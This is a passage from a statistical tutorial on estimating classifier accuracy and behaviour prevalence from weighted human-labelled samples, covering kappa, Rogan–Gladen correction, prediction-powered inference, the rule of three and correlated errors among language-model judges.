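where the sum covers only the labelled conversations. This estimate is right on average because conversation *i* enters the sample with probability π_i and then counts 1/π_i times. Across many possible samples, it therefore contributes π_i × x_i / π_i, which is x_i. Adding up these contributions over all conversations gives the true number of misses. The same reasoning applies to correct flags, false alarms and correct negatives.

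The method requires the company to know each conversation's chance of being selected, and every chance must be above zero. Weighting cannot account for a group of conversations that could never enter the sample.

Each label in the company's first three strata has a weight of 10, and each agreed negative has a weight of 970. In the most likely outcome, the 100 agreed negatives contain no positives. The estimated table is then:

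| | Reference label positive | Reference label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks positive | 138 × 10 = 1,380 | 82 × 10 = 820 | 2,200 |
| A marks negative | 40 × 10 = 400 | 40 × 10 + 100 × 970 = 97,400 | 97,800 |
| Total | 1,780 | 98,220 | 100,000 |

The company calculates every measure from these totals with the usual formulas. Specificity is 97,400 out of 98,220, or 99.2%. Observed agreement is 0.9878 and expected agreement is 0.9610, so kappa is 0.69. This is slightly above the true value of 0.67 because the sample contained none of the 97 misses among the agreed negatives. One such miss in the sample would have lowered the estimate to 0.55.

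Weighting the sampled items is different from using the weighted kappa for ordered ratings, which weights the types of disagreement. Software functions called "weighted kappa" often calculate the version for ordered ratings, so the company should check the function or calculate kappa from the table.

Weighted sensitivity, precision and kappa are ratios or combinations of estimated totals. Unlike the totals, they are biased, but usually only slightly if each stratum has enough labels.

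### An interval that follows the sampling design

The weighted table adds up to 100,000 conversations, but people labelled only 400 of them. If the company enters the weighted counts into ordinary software, it will probably treat them as 100,000 separate labels and give a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.67 to 0.70, which is much too narrow.

A bootstrap can match the sampling design by resampling within each stratum, drawing 100 labels with replacement from the 100 in the first, 120 from the 120 in the second, and so on. Drawing 400 labels from the whole sample at once would let the number from each stratum vary, although the company had fixed those numbers in advance.

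By a rough calculation, the stratified bootstrap interval would run from about 0.64 to 0.73. This is still too narrow if the 100 agreed negatives contain no positives, because none of the resamples will contain any either. The company would be assuming that A and B never miss the same case. By a common Bayesian method, a sample of 100 with no positives is compatible with a true share of positives of up to about 2.5%. Allowing for that uncertainty lowers the bottom of the interval to about 0.4. The agreed negatives are the easiest stratum to label, but their large weight makes them the main source of uncertainty.

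The patient example shows how much the choice of interval can matter. Bhasin and colleagues report a corrected sensitivity of 62%, with an interval of 55% to 68%. That interval appears far too narrow, because the estimate depends on three misses among 50 unflagged patients. The paper also gives an interval of 83.8% to 97.9% for the share of unflagged patients who don't have the disease. In a cohort with 1,000 unflagged patients, that range implies 21 to 162 missed cases and a sensitivity of about 38% to 82%.

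### Over-sampling uncertain scores in crash reports

In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) used weighting to check a classifier that looks for mentions of a pregnant person involved in the crash in Texas police reports on road crashes. They used a keyword screen to select 6,840 of about five million reports. The classifier, a model called Jev, gave each selected report a probability of containing such a mention, and 5,333 scored above the 0.5 cut-off.

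Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so a random sample would have contained very few uncertain cases. Rafe and Das instead sampled about a fifth of the reports with middling probabilities and less than 2% of the others.

| Jev's probability | Reports | Drawn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | 1,467 | 25 | 58.7 |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 292 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 5,081 | 100 | 50.8 |

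They drew 100 reports from the top group because a sample of 15 would have given each report a weight above 300, and a single labelling mistake there could have dominated the estimate of specificity. The coders used the same written criteria as the model and read the reports in random order without seeing Jev's probabilities. They could mark a report as uncertain, which removed it from the calculation.

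The remaining 174 reports contained 146 correct flags, 27 correct negatives, one miss and no false alarms. Sensitivity was 99.3% before weighting and 99.9% after. The miss had a middling score and therefore a weight of only 4.9, while most of the correct flags had weights of about 51. If the miss had been in the lowest group, weighted sensitivity would have been about 98.9%.

The weights made little difference here because Jev made almost no errors, but the calculation still depends on them. Rafe and Das write that sampling on the classifier's own measure identifies sensitivity and specificity within the sampled population. This is true of their weighted rates but not of unweighted counts, as the patient example shows.

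The specificity estimate is less certain than it looks. The paper reports 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%, because a bootstrap can't produce a false alarm when the sample contains none. With only 27 true negatives, the real specificity could plausibly be as low as about 91%. When Rafe and Das estimate the number of crashes, they account for this by drawing specificity from a probability distribution that allows for unseen false alarms. They draw sensitivity from a bootstrap within the strata. They also calculate that if every report the coders couldn't settle counted against the classifier, sensitivity would still be at least 99.7%, but specificity could fall to 97.1%.

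Reports that were hard for the model to classify were also hard for the coders. Two coders agreed more than 90% of the time when Jev's probability was very low or very high, but only about two-thirds of the time when it was in between. Both coders read 229 reports, and their overall kappa was 0.944 on the 212 that both labelled definitively. This kappa appears to be unweighted, so it doesn't show how well the coders would agree on a random sample of the 6,840 reports.

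### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

Weighting can also move raw agreement and kappa in opposite directions. *Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026) studied whether financial markets react when American politicians press the Federal Reserve to change interest rates. Three language models voted on whether each event in a set of Reuters news reports showed dovish pressure (for lower rates), hawkish pressure (for higher rates) or neither.

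Hawkish events were rare, so the researchers sampled by the models' majority label, taking 100 dovish events, 75 hawkish and 75 neither. Three economics students labelled all 250 without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The students gave three different labels to ten events, which left 240 with a student majority label.

| Students' majority label | Models: dovish | Models: hawkish | Models: neither |
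|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 77 | 1 | 2 |
| Hawkish | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Neither | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Agreement within the column | 79% | 64% | 93% |

The models and the students agreed on 189 of the 240 events, or 78.8%. Baretti and colleagues report 81% agreement after weighting. The models were least reliable when they labelled an event hawkish, and such events made up 30% of the sample but far less of the full set. The paper's counts imply 579 dovish events, 87 hawkish ones and about 257 labelled as neither. Weighting by these counts gives 81.7% agreement, close to the published figure, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

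The published kappa of 0.68 matches the unweighted table, although it appears beside the weighted agreement. Weighting the table by the same counts gives a kappa of about 0.67. Weighting raises agreement but slightly lowers kappa, because it makes dovish events more dominant and so increases how often the models and students would agree by chance. The difference in kappa is too small to matter in this study, but it shows that the change in kappa can't be inferred from the change in raw agreement.

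Weighting has a larger effect on sensitivity to hawkish pressure. In the sample, the models found 47 of the 50 hawkish events, or 94%. The three misses came from a stratum with a larger weight, so they represent about 11 events, while the 47 correctly labelled events represent about 56. Weighted sensitivity is about 84%, but this estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three misses.

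Leaving out the ten events without a majority label also makes agreement look somewhat better, because these were probably among the hardest. Baretti and colleagues address this by comparing each student with each model on 225 events, including those with no majority, and found agreement of 62.7% to 75.1%. The students agreed with each other 67% to 68% of the time, so the models agreed with a student about as often as another student did.

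The researchers argue that checking the final label also captures errors from earlier stages. The check can catch irrelevant events that those stages wrongly kept, but the validation sample came only from the 923 events, out of 7,707, that passed an earlier filter. Any real case of political pressure among the other 6,784 had no chance of being selected, so weighting can't account for it.

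## Estimating how often the behaviour occurs in traffic

Classifier A flags 2.2% of the company's conversations, but the behaviour occurs in 1.88% of them. The flag rate is too high because A's 820 false alarms outnumber the 497 real cases it misses. Evaluators can correct the flag rate using either the classifier's sensitivity and specificity or its average error on labelled conversations. The two methods need different kinds of labelled sample, and both can give absurd results with the wrong kind.

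### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the prevalence, f the flag rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The classifier correctly flags a share Se × θ of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp)(1 − θ). Together these make up the flag rate:

f = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

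θ = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator, Youden's J, measures how much more often the classifier flags a positive item than a negative one. The correction works only if J is above zero.

Across all the company's traffic, A has a sensitivity of 0.7352 and a specificity of 0.9916. Calculated from unrounded figures, the numerator is 0.01364 and the denominator is 0.7269, so the corrected rate is 1.88%, which equals the true prevalence.

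If the company instead uses the unweighted error rates from its enriched sample, the result is

(0.022 + 0.6306 − 1) / (0.7753 + 0.6306 − 1) = −0.86

A prevalence of −86% is impossible. A classifier with 63% specificity would flag at least 37% of any traffic, so no prevalence could produce a flag rate of 2.2%. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero would hide the mistake and report that the behaviour never occurs.

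With the weighted error rates from the same sample, the correction gives 1.78%, which the company could have read directly from the weighted table as the share of positives. The corrected rate and this share always match when the weighted table has the same flag rate as the traffic, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful when sensitivity and specificity come from a different set of items.

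For a rare behaviour, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If the company underestimated A's specificity by half a percentage point, it would calculate a corrected rate of 1.20% instead of 1.88%. Underestimating sensitivity by five percentage points would raise the corrected rate only from 1.88% to 2.02%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a weighted sample and estimate the daily share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias is large enough to look like a real change. By the first rule, the company in the example should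 correct A's flag rate, because A wrongly flags 0.84% of negatives, which is more than a tenth of its 2.2% flag rate.

The choice of reference labels can affect an estimate as much as the correction does. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to label the purpose of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The correction lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and that of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. The corrected educational share would have been 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the reference and 24.0% with the other's.

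### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses this approximate variance:

Var(θ) ≈ [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here N is the number of items that only the classifier has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of items with negative and positive reference labels. Running the classifier on more traffic shrinks only the first term. The formula assumes that the labelled items are random samples of the true negatives and true positives, so a weighted sample needs a different interval, such as a stratified bootstrap interval.

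The paper tested a slightly adjusted version of this interval in simulations with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Each simulation used 1,000 items labelled by the judge alone and 200 with reference labels. The 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested, from 0% to 100%. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few of those rates. The paper also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. This test treated the votes as correct and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For six models, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

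A valid correction may still give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. The paper derives when correction lowers the variance, assuming that the judge can label unlimited items. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and at that level correction helps only when the true rate is close to 50%. By the same formula, both would have to be above about 99% for a behaviour with a prevalence of 1%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

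The paper proposes reducing the variance by choosing how many labels to spend on each true class. A team first labels a pilot of about ten positives and ten negatives, then sets

m₀ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)] × m₁

For classifier A and a budget of 400 labels, the rule gives about 355 negatives and 45 positives. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about eight positives, and finding 45 this way would take about 2,400 labels. The rule is therefore practical mainly for teams that already have a supply of known positives.

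### Failures with few labels or a weak classifier

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommended items that were not in a catalogue. A language model judge decided whether each title was in the catalogue, and a person labelled 201 titles to check the judge. For the film catalogue, the judge marked 0.6% to 2.7% of each model's recommendations as missing. The Rogan–Gladen correction made three of these four rates negative.

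The negative rates seem to come from a single mistake by the judge on a film that did exist. Ravikumar attributes them to having only three labelled titles that were truly missing from the film catalogue, but the paper's figures imply that the judge was right about all three and wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled films that did exist. That mistake produces a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four flag rates. With one error in 40, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 13%, so the sample was too small to correct such low flag rates.

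Ravikumar stratified the sample by an earlier judgment of whether each title was in the catalogue, so it also contained a larger share of missing titles than the full set. The published corrections for a toy catalogue match the unweighted counts. The film correction may therefore contain a smaller version of the mistake that produced −86% for the company. Ravikumar sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

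The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects. With a flag rate of 0, a measured sensitivity of 0 and no false alarms, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. A check that never flags anything gives the same result at any defect rate, so only the human review provides information about the true rate.

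Less extreme cases also give useless results, because dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two language models to judge answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. For biology answers by the model Gemma 3 12B, J was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. The corrected intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low.

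A high J isn't enough to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour precisely, though. Classifier A has a J of 0.73, but if the company estimated A's error rates from 400 random conversations, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for an estimate from the human labels alone.

Some evaluators limit how much their results depend on the correction. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the agreed limits of a task, verifies some violations mechanically and uses a judge to look for others. It applies the Rogan–Gladen formula only to the part of the result that comes from the judge, and treats the corrected figure as a secondary check on the main results.

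### Adding the average error

The second method corrects the flag rate directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Evaluators label a random sample of traffic and count each missed case as +1, each false alarm as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. They then add the average of these errors to the flag rate:

θ = f + (misses − false alarms) / n

where n is the number of labelled items. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version of this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI.

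Suppose the company labels 400 random conversations. A flags ten of them, and eight of the 400 actually show the behaviour, so A has two more false alarms than misses. The average error is −2/400, or −0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.2% − 0.5% = 1.7%.

The variance of the estimate is approximately the variance of the errors divided by n, plus f(1 − f)/N. The second term is very small when the classifier has labelled all the traffic. Large-sample intervals based on this variance can still be unreliable when errors are rare. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain about two of A's misses on average, and none about 14% of the time.

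Because only the average error matters, misses and false alarms can cancel out. Ravikumar chose the recommender judge partly for this reason. Of the 201 titles, the judge wrongly marked 16 as absent from the catalogue and eight as present, so its estimate of the share in the catalogue was only 4 percentage points too low. A common text-matching rule had nearly as good an F1 (0.86, compared with 0.90 for the judge), but its estimate was 14 points too high.

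### Tuning how much the classifier counts

The PPI estimate can also be written as the share of positives in the labelled sample minus the difference between the sample's flag rate and the traffic's. In the example, 2.0% of the labelled conversations are positive. A flags 2.5% of the labelled conversations but only 2.2% of all traffic, so the sample probably contains slightly too many positives, and PPI subtracts the full 0.3-point difference from the 2.0%.

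A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies this adjustment by a factor λ:

θ = share of positives in the sample + λ × (f − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the classifier. Evaluators therefore choose the λ that gives the lowest variance. When the classifier has judged far more items than people have labelled, that λ is the covariance of the human labels and the classifier's verdicts, divided by the variance of the verdicts. For A it is about 0.62, so the estimate becomes 2.0% − 0.19%, or 1.81%.

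As a classifier gets worse, the best λ approaches zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ gave the estimates closest to the models' true accuracy overall, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless.

### How much precision each estimator gains

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the variances of these estimators mathematically for random labelled samples. In large samples, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the classifier is perfect. Optimally tuned PPI++ has an even lower variance and reaches the theoretical minimum for yes-or-no labels.

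Their efficient estimator, which also reaches this minimum, has a simple form for yes-or-no labels. If P is the classifier's precision and M is the share of unflagged items that are truly positive,

θ = f × P + (1 − f) × M

For A, this is 2.2% × 62.7% + 97.8% × 0.51%, or 1.88%.

They checked these results by simulating 2,000 items with 1%, 5% or 10% of them labelled. Prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When both were 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The simulations did not include behaviours as rare as the company's.

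The researchers also used Chatbot Arena votes to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison covered 414 to 494 votes, 10% of which served as the labelled sample. Across 1,000 random splits, PPI++ produced 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would have been even narrower, at about 0.24 to 0.26 by a rough calculation. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and appear to have added little or nothing to the human votes.

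The company's example gives the same order. These are approximate standard errors for a budget of 400 labels:

| Estimator | How the 400 items are drawn | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Random | 0.75 points |
| Human labels alone | Random | 0.68 points |
| PPI | Random | 0.57 points |
| PPI++ | Random | 0.50 points |
| Weighted labels | Enriched with disputes | 0.32 points |

Choosing which conversations to label helps more here than choosing between the estimators for a random sample. As before, the advantage disappears if 1% of the agreed negatives show the behaviour instead of 0.1%.

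### Which samples each method can use

PPI assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic. The company's enriched sample contains 40 misses and 82 false alarms, so its unweighted average error is −10.5 percentage points. Adding this to the flag rate gives −8.3%, another impossible value.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes only that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled sample and the traffic. If the company's labelled sample has 200 randomly chosen positives and 200 randomly chosen negatives, the correction still gives about 1.88%, apart from chance error. PPI gives about 15%, because half the sample is positive and A's misses there greatly outnumber its false alarms.

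*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* demonstrates this advantage in a simulation. The true rate was 50% in the test data and varied from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Of the five estimators compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout. The simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, but they may vary in real data, especially if the labelled positives are known, blatant cases. Reusing one labelled set for several models carries a similar risk.

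### Stratified and doubly robust estimates

PPI can use an enriched sample if evaluators correct each stratum separately. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) develops this approach. In each stratum h, evaluators add the average labelled error ē_h to the flag rate f_h. They then combine the results using W_h, the stratum's share of traffic:

θ = Σ W_h (f_h + ē_h)

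| Stratum | Share of traffic | Average error in the labels | Change to the flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1.0% | −10% | −0.10 points |
| Only A positive | 1.2% | −60% | −0.72 points |
| Only B positive | 0.8% | +50% | +0.40 points |
| Both negative | 97.0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | −0.42 points |

The estimate is 2.2% − 0.42%, or 1.78%, which again matches the weighted share of positives. A's verdict is the same for every conversation in a stratum, so it adds no information beyond the strata. Stratified PPI improves on the weighted labels only if the classifier also provides something that varies within a stratum, such as a score.

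A doubly robust estimator can use such scores with any known sampling design. Let g_i be the predicted chance that item i is positive, y_i its reference label and π_i its chance of selection. Then

θ = (1/N) × [Σ g_i over all items + Σ (y_i − g_i)/π_i over labelled items]

Here N is the total number of items. The first sum adds the predictions for all items, and the second corrects them using the labelled items, with each error multiplied by its sampling weight. With A's verdicts as the predictions, the enriched sample has 40 misses and 82 false alarms, all with a weight of 10. The formula gives (2,200 + 400 − 820)/100,000, or 1.78%.

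The estimate is called "doubly robust" because, in general, it is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. When evaluators draw the sample themselves, they know the selection chances, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends this design for evaluations in which a model rates every item and people rate a subset.

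The closely related method in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) also lets the chance of being labelled vary between items. Ordinary PPI is the special case in which every item has the same chance. Varying the chance does not guarantee reliable intervals for rare behaviours. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) tested a method that adapts its sampling as labels arrive and found that, on a dataset of rare events, the method's intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

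If a team trains the predictor on the same labels it uses for the correction, the predictor's errors look smaller than they are. In a simulation with 200 labelled items out of 2,000, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. This rose to 94.0% with cross-fitting, which divides the labelled items into groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the other groups.

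### How many human labels are needed

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* derives a formula for the number of human labels that a doubly robust estimate needs. Let n* be the number of random human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, and R² the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's ratings explain. If people label a random fraction π of the N items,

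N/n* = 1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π

The paper gives an example with n* = 200 and R² = 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, people need to label only 65 of them. Rating more items with the judge has diminishing returns, because people must always label at least n*(1 − R²) items, or 60 in this example.

Sampling strata at different rates can further reduce the number of human labels needed. In another of the paper's examples, the judge rates 500 items in each of two strata, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best design uses 33 human labels in the first and 61 in the second, a total of 94. By the paper's formula, labelling the same fraction of both would take about 101.

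For yes-or-no labels, R² is the squared correlation between labels and verdicts, and it is close to kappa squared when the flag rate is similar to the prevalence. Classifier A has a kappa of 0.67 in traffic and an R² of 0.45, so using its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 45%. The 400 labels in the enriched sample give about as precise an estimate of the prevalence as 1,850 random labels would. A random sample combined with A's verdicts would need about 1,020 labels to match that precision.

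These calculations need a value for R² before the main labelling begins. The paper suggests planning with a deliberately low value, because a small or unrepresentative pilot can overestimate R² and leave the study with too few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for similar calculations for teams that want to detect a difference of a given size.

### Choosing an estimator

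| Labels available | Suitable estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the traffic | PPI++ | Too few positives |
| Random samples of flagged and unflagged items | f × P + (1 − f) × M | Too few misses among the unflagged items |
| Disagreement-enriched sample with known selection chances | Weighted labels, or a doubly robust estimate if scores are available | Heavily weighted agreed negatives |
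| Known positives and negatives, or labels from other traffic | Rogan–Gladen | Different sensitivity or specificity in the traffic |
| Enriched sample with unknown selection chances | None of these | Errors of unknown size and direction |

In the last case, the team should label a new sample in which each item's chance of being selected is known. If it can't, it should report the share of traffic the classifier flags, without presenting that share as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

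The company should estimate prevalence from its weighted labels, which give 1.78%. Because up to about 2.5% of the agreed negatives could still show the behaviour, the prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 4.2%. A's flag rate of 2.2% lies within that range, so the company can't yet tell whether it is too high or too low.

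## Finding what the classifier misses in the easy majority

The company's range for prevalence, 1.6% to 4.2%, is wide mainly because people labelled only 100 of the 97,000 conversations that neither classifier flagged. A's false alarms are easier to study than its misses because they are all among the 2,200 conversations it flagged, so a few hundred labels are enough to estimate them well. Its misses could be anywhere in the other 97,800, and B flagged only some of them.

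Labelling more of the flagged conversations can't show how many real cases the classifier missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels on the selected items alone cannot put any useful limit on the number of relevant items left out. Suppose two companies have identical flagged conversations, but the unflagged ones contain no real cases at one company and thousands at the other. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would produce the same labels at both.

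### The weight of one missed case

If the 100 labelled agreed negatives contain no positives, A's estimated sensitivity is 1,380 out of 1,780, or 77.5%. Each positive among them would represent 970 conversations, so one would reduce the estimate to 1,380 out of 2,750, or 50%, and two would reduce it to 37%.

In the example, 0.1% of the agreed negatives really show the behaviour, and the true sensitivity is 73.5%. The company would nearly always find either none of these cases, and estimate a sensitivity of roughly 77.5%, or one, and estimate roughly 50%.

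A labelling mistake carries the same weight as a real miss, so a second person should check every positive the first labeller finds among the agreed negatives.

### The rule of three

A sample with no positives still leaves room for some in the stratum. Suppose that a share *p* of the stratum shows the behaviour. A random sample of *n* items then contains no positives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95% confidence statement is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

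(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

With the company's 100 labels, the limit is 3%, or about 2,900 missed cases. This is slightly more conservative than the 2.5% Bayesian limit used for the prevalence range. The table shows how the limit changes with more labels, with the company's estimates for the other strata held fixed.

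| Agreed negatives labelled, none positive | Upper limit on the share positive | Cases that both classifiers could have missed | Lowest sensitivity for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,910 | 29% |
| 300 | 1% | 970 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 291 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 97 | 74% |

The company would probably find at least one positive in a sample of 3,000. If 0.1% of the agreed negatives show the behaviour, a sample of that size would contain three positives on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. Finding three would still be useful, because it would put the number of shared misses between about 20 and 280, and A's sensitivity between about 67% and 77%.

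Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid audit that can rule out *m* misses among N₀ excluded items requires labelling a number of them proportional to N₀/m, even if the auditors use earlier labels to choose each item and also label everything the classifier selected. For 97 misses among 97,000 excluded conversations, N₀/m is 1,000, and the rule of three gives three times that, or 3,000 labels.

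Sensitivity can also be low even when missed cases are a small share of all items. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the total, so sensitivity is only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how researchers design language model benchmarks, includes an audit of this kind. Its first filter discarded 980,323 publication records. The author checked a random 200 of these and found none that belonged in the survey. By the rule of three, the filter could still have wrongly discarded up to about 14,700 records, roughly as many as the 14,767 in the final collection. The paper rightly presents its counts as sample results, not as estimates of the error in the whole population.

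An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. If the company added all 2,900 possible misses to its 1,780 estimated cases, it would report a prevalence of 4.7%, more than twice the true figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservative limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the sample with other information about the rate. The company could use an earlier audit of similar traffic, for example. The result would then depend on how similar the traffic is, so the company should report the prior information along with the result.

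### Errors that two classifiers share

A small sample of agreed negatives would be less worrying if A and B rarely missed the same case. The company can calculate how many cases both would miss if their misses were independent. According to its weighted labels, both classifiers catch 900 cases, only A catches 480 and only B catches 400. Among the cases that A catches, B therefore misses 480 for every 900 it catches. If B does equally well on the cases that A misses, where it catches 400, then both miss 400 × 480/900, or about 213.

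This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to help people decide when to stop searching a document collection, and the estimator worked well in simulations. The company's figure of 213 is more than twice the 97 shared misses in the example, so the example is optimistic even for independent classifiers. Two language models probably aren't independent.

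Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language model judges make errors on the same items. The judges chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. Among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges with the formula

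n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The ten judges provided about as much independent evidence as 3.5.

Stronger judges had more errors in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different developers did not lower the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini judges. Differences in how hard the items were for the open-weight judges didn't explain the correlation.

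If the same correlations applied to A's and B's misses, the company's estimates would change considerably. A correlation of 0.21 would imply about 510 shared misses and a sensitivity of 60% for A. A correlation of 0.56 would imply roughly 3,500 shared misses and a sensitivity of about 26%, although a sample of 100 agreed negatives would then have only about a 3% chance of containing no positives. These figures are rough, because correlations between errors in choosing the better response may not apply to missed cases of a rare behaviour.

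Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The paper's counts imply that all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, so a sample of disagreements among these models would have missed those items. Some of these may not be clear errors, since Kohli chose many items that divided people. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

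Models may share errors because they have similar training data, training methods or architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same developer or of similar size agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. The 60% figure shows that models share misconceptions, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong on the same question. Two classifiers that are both wrong about a yes-or-no label always give the same answer, so for these labels only the frequency of shared errors matters.

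The rubric is another common source of shared errors. If it omits a form of the behaviour, every judge that receives it may miss that form.

### Specificity for very rare behaviours

Suppose a behaviour occurs in only 5 of 100,000 conversations. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 100 of the others. Even if it caught all five real cases, its precision would be about 5 out of 105, or less than 5%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, calculates that GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0% if 2% of citations were invented.

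The classifier in this example needs a false-positive rate of at most 5 per 100,000 (a specificity of 99.995%) to produce no more false flags than there are real cases. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3/0.00005, or 60,000, labelled negatives with no false flags.

Evaluators can estimate precision and the false-positive rate by labelling only the conversations the classifier flags, because these include every false positive. If the classifier flags 105 of 100,000 unlabelled conversations, and human readers confirm five and reject 100, precision is 4.8%. The false-positive rate is about 100 in 100,000, since nearly all the conversations are negative. If there are too many flagged conversations to read, evaluators can label a random sample of them.

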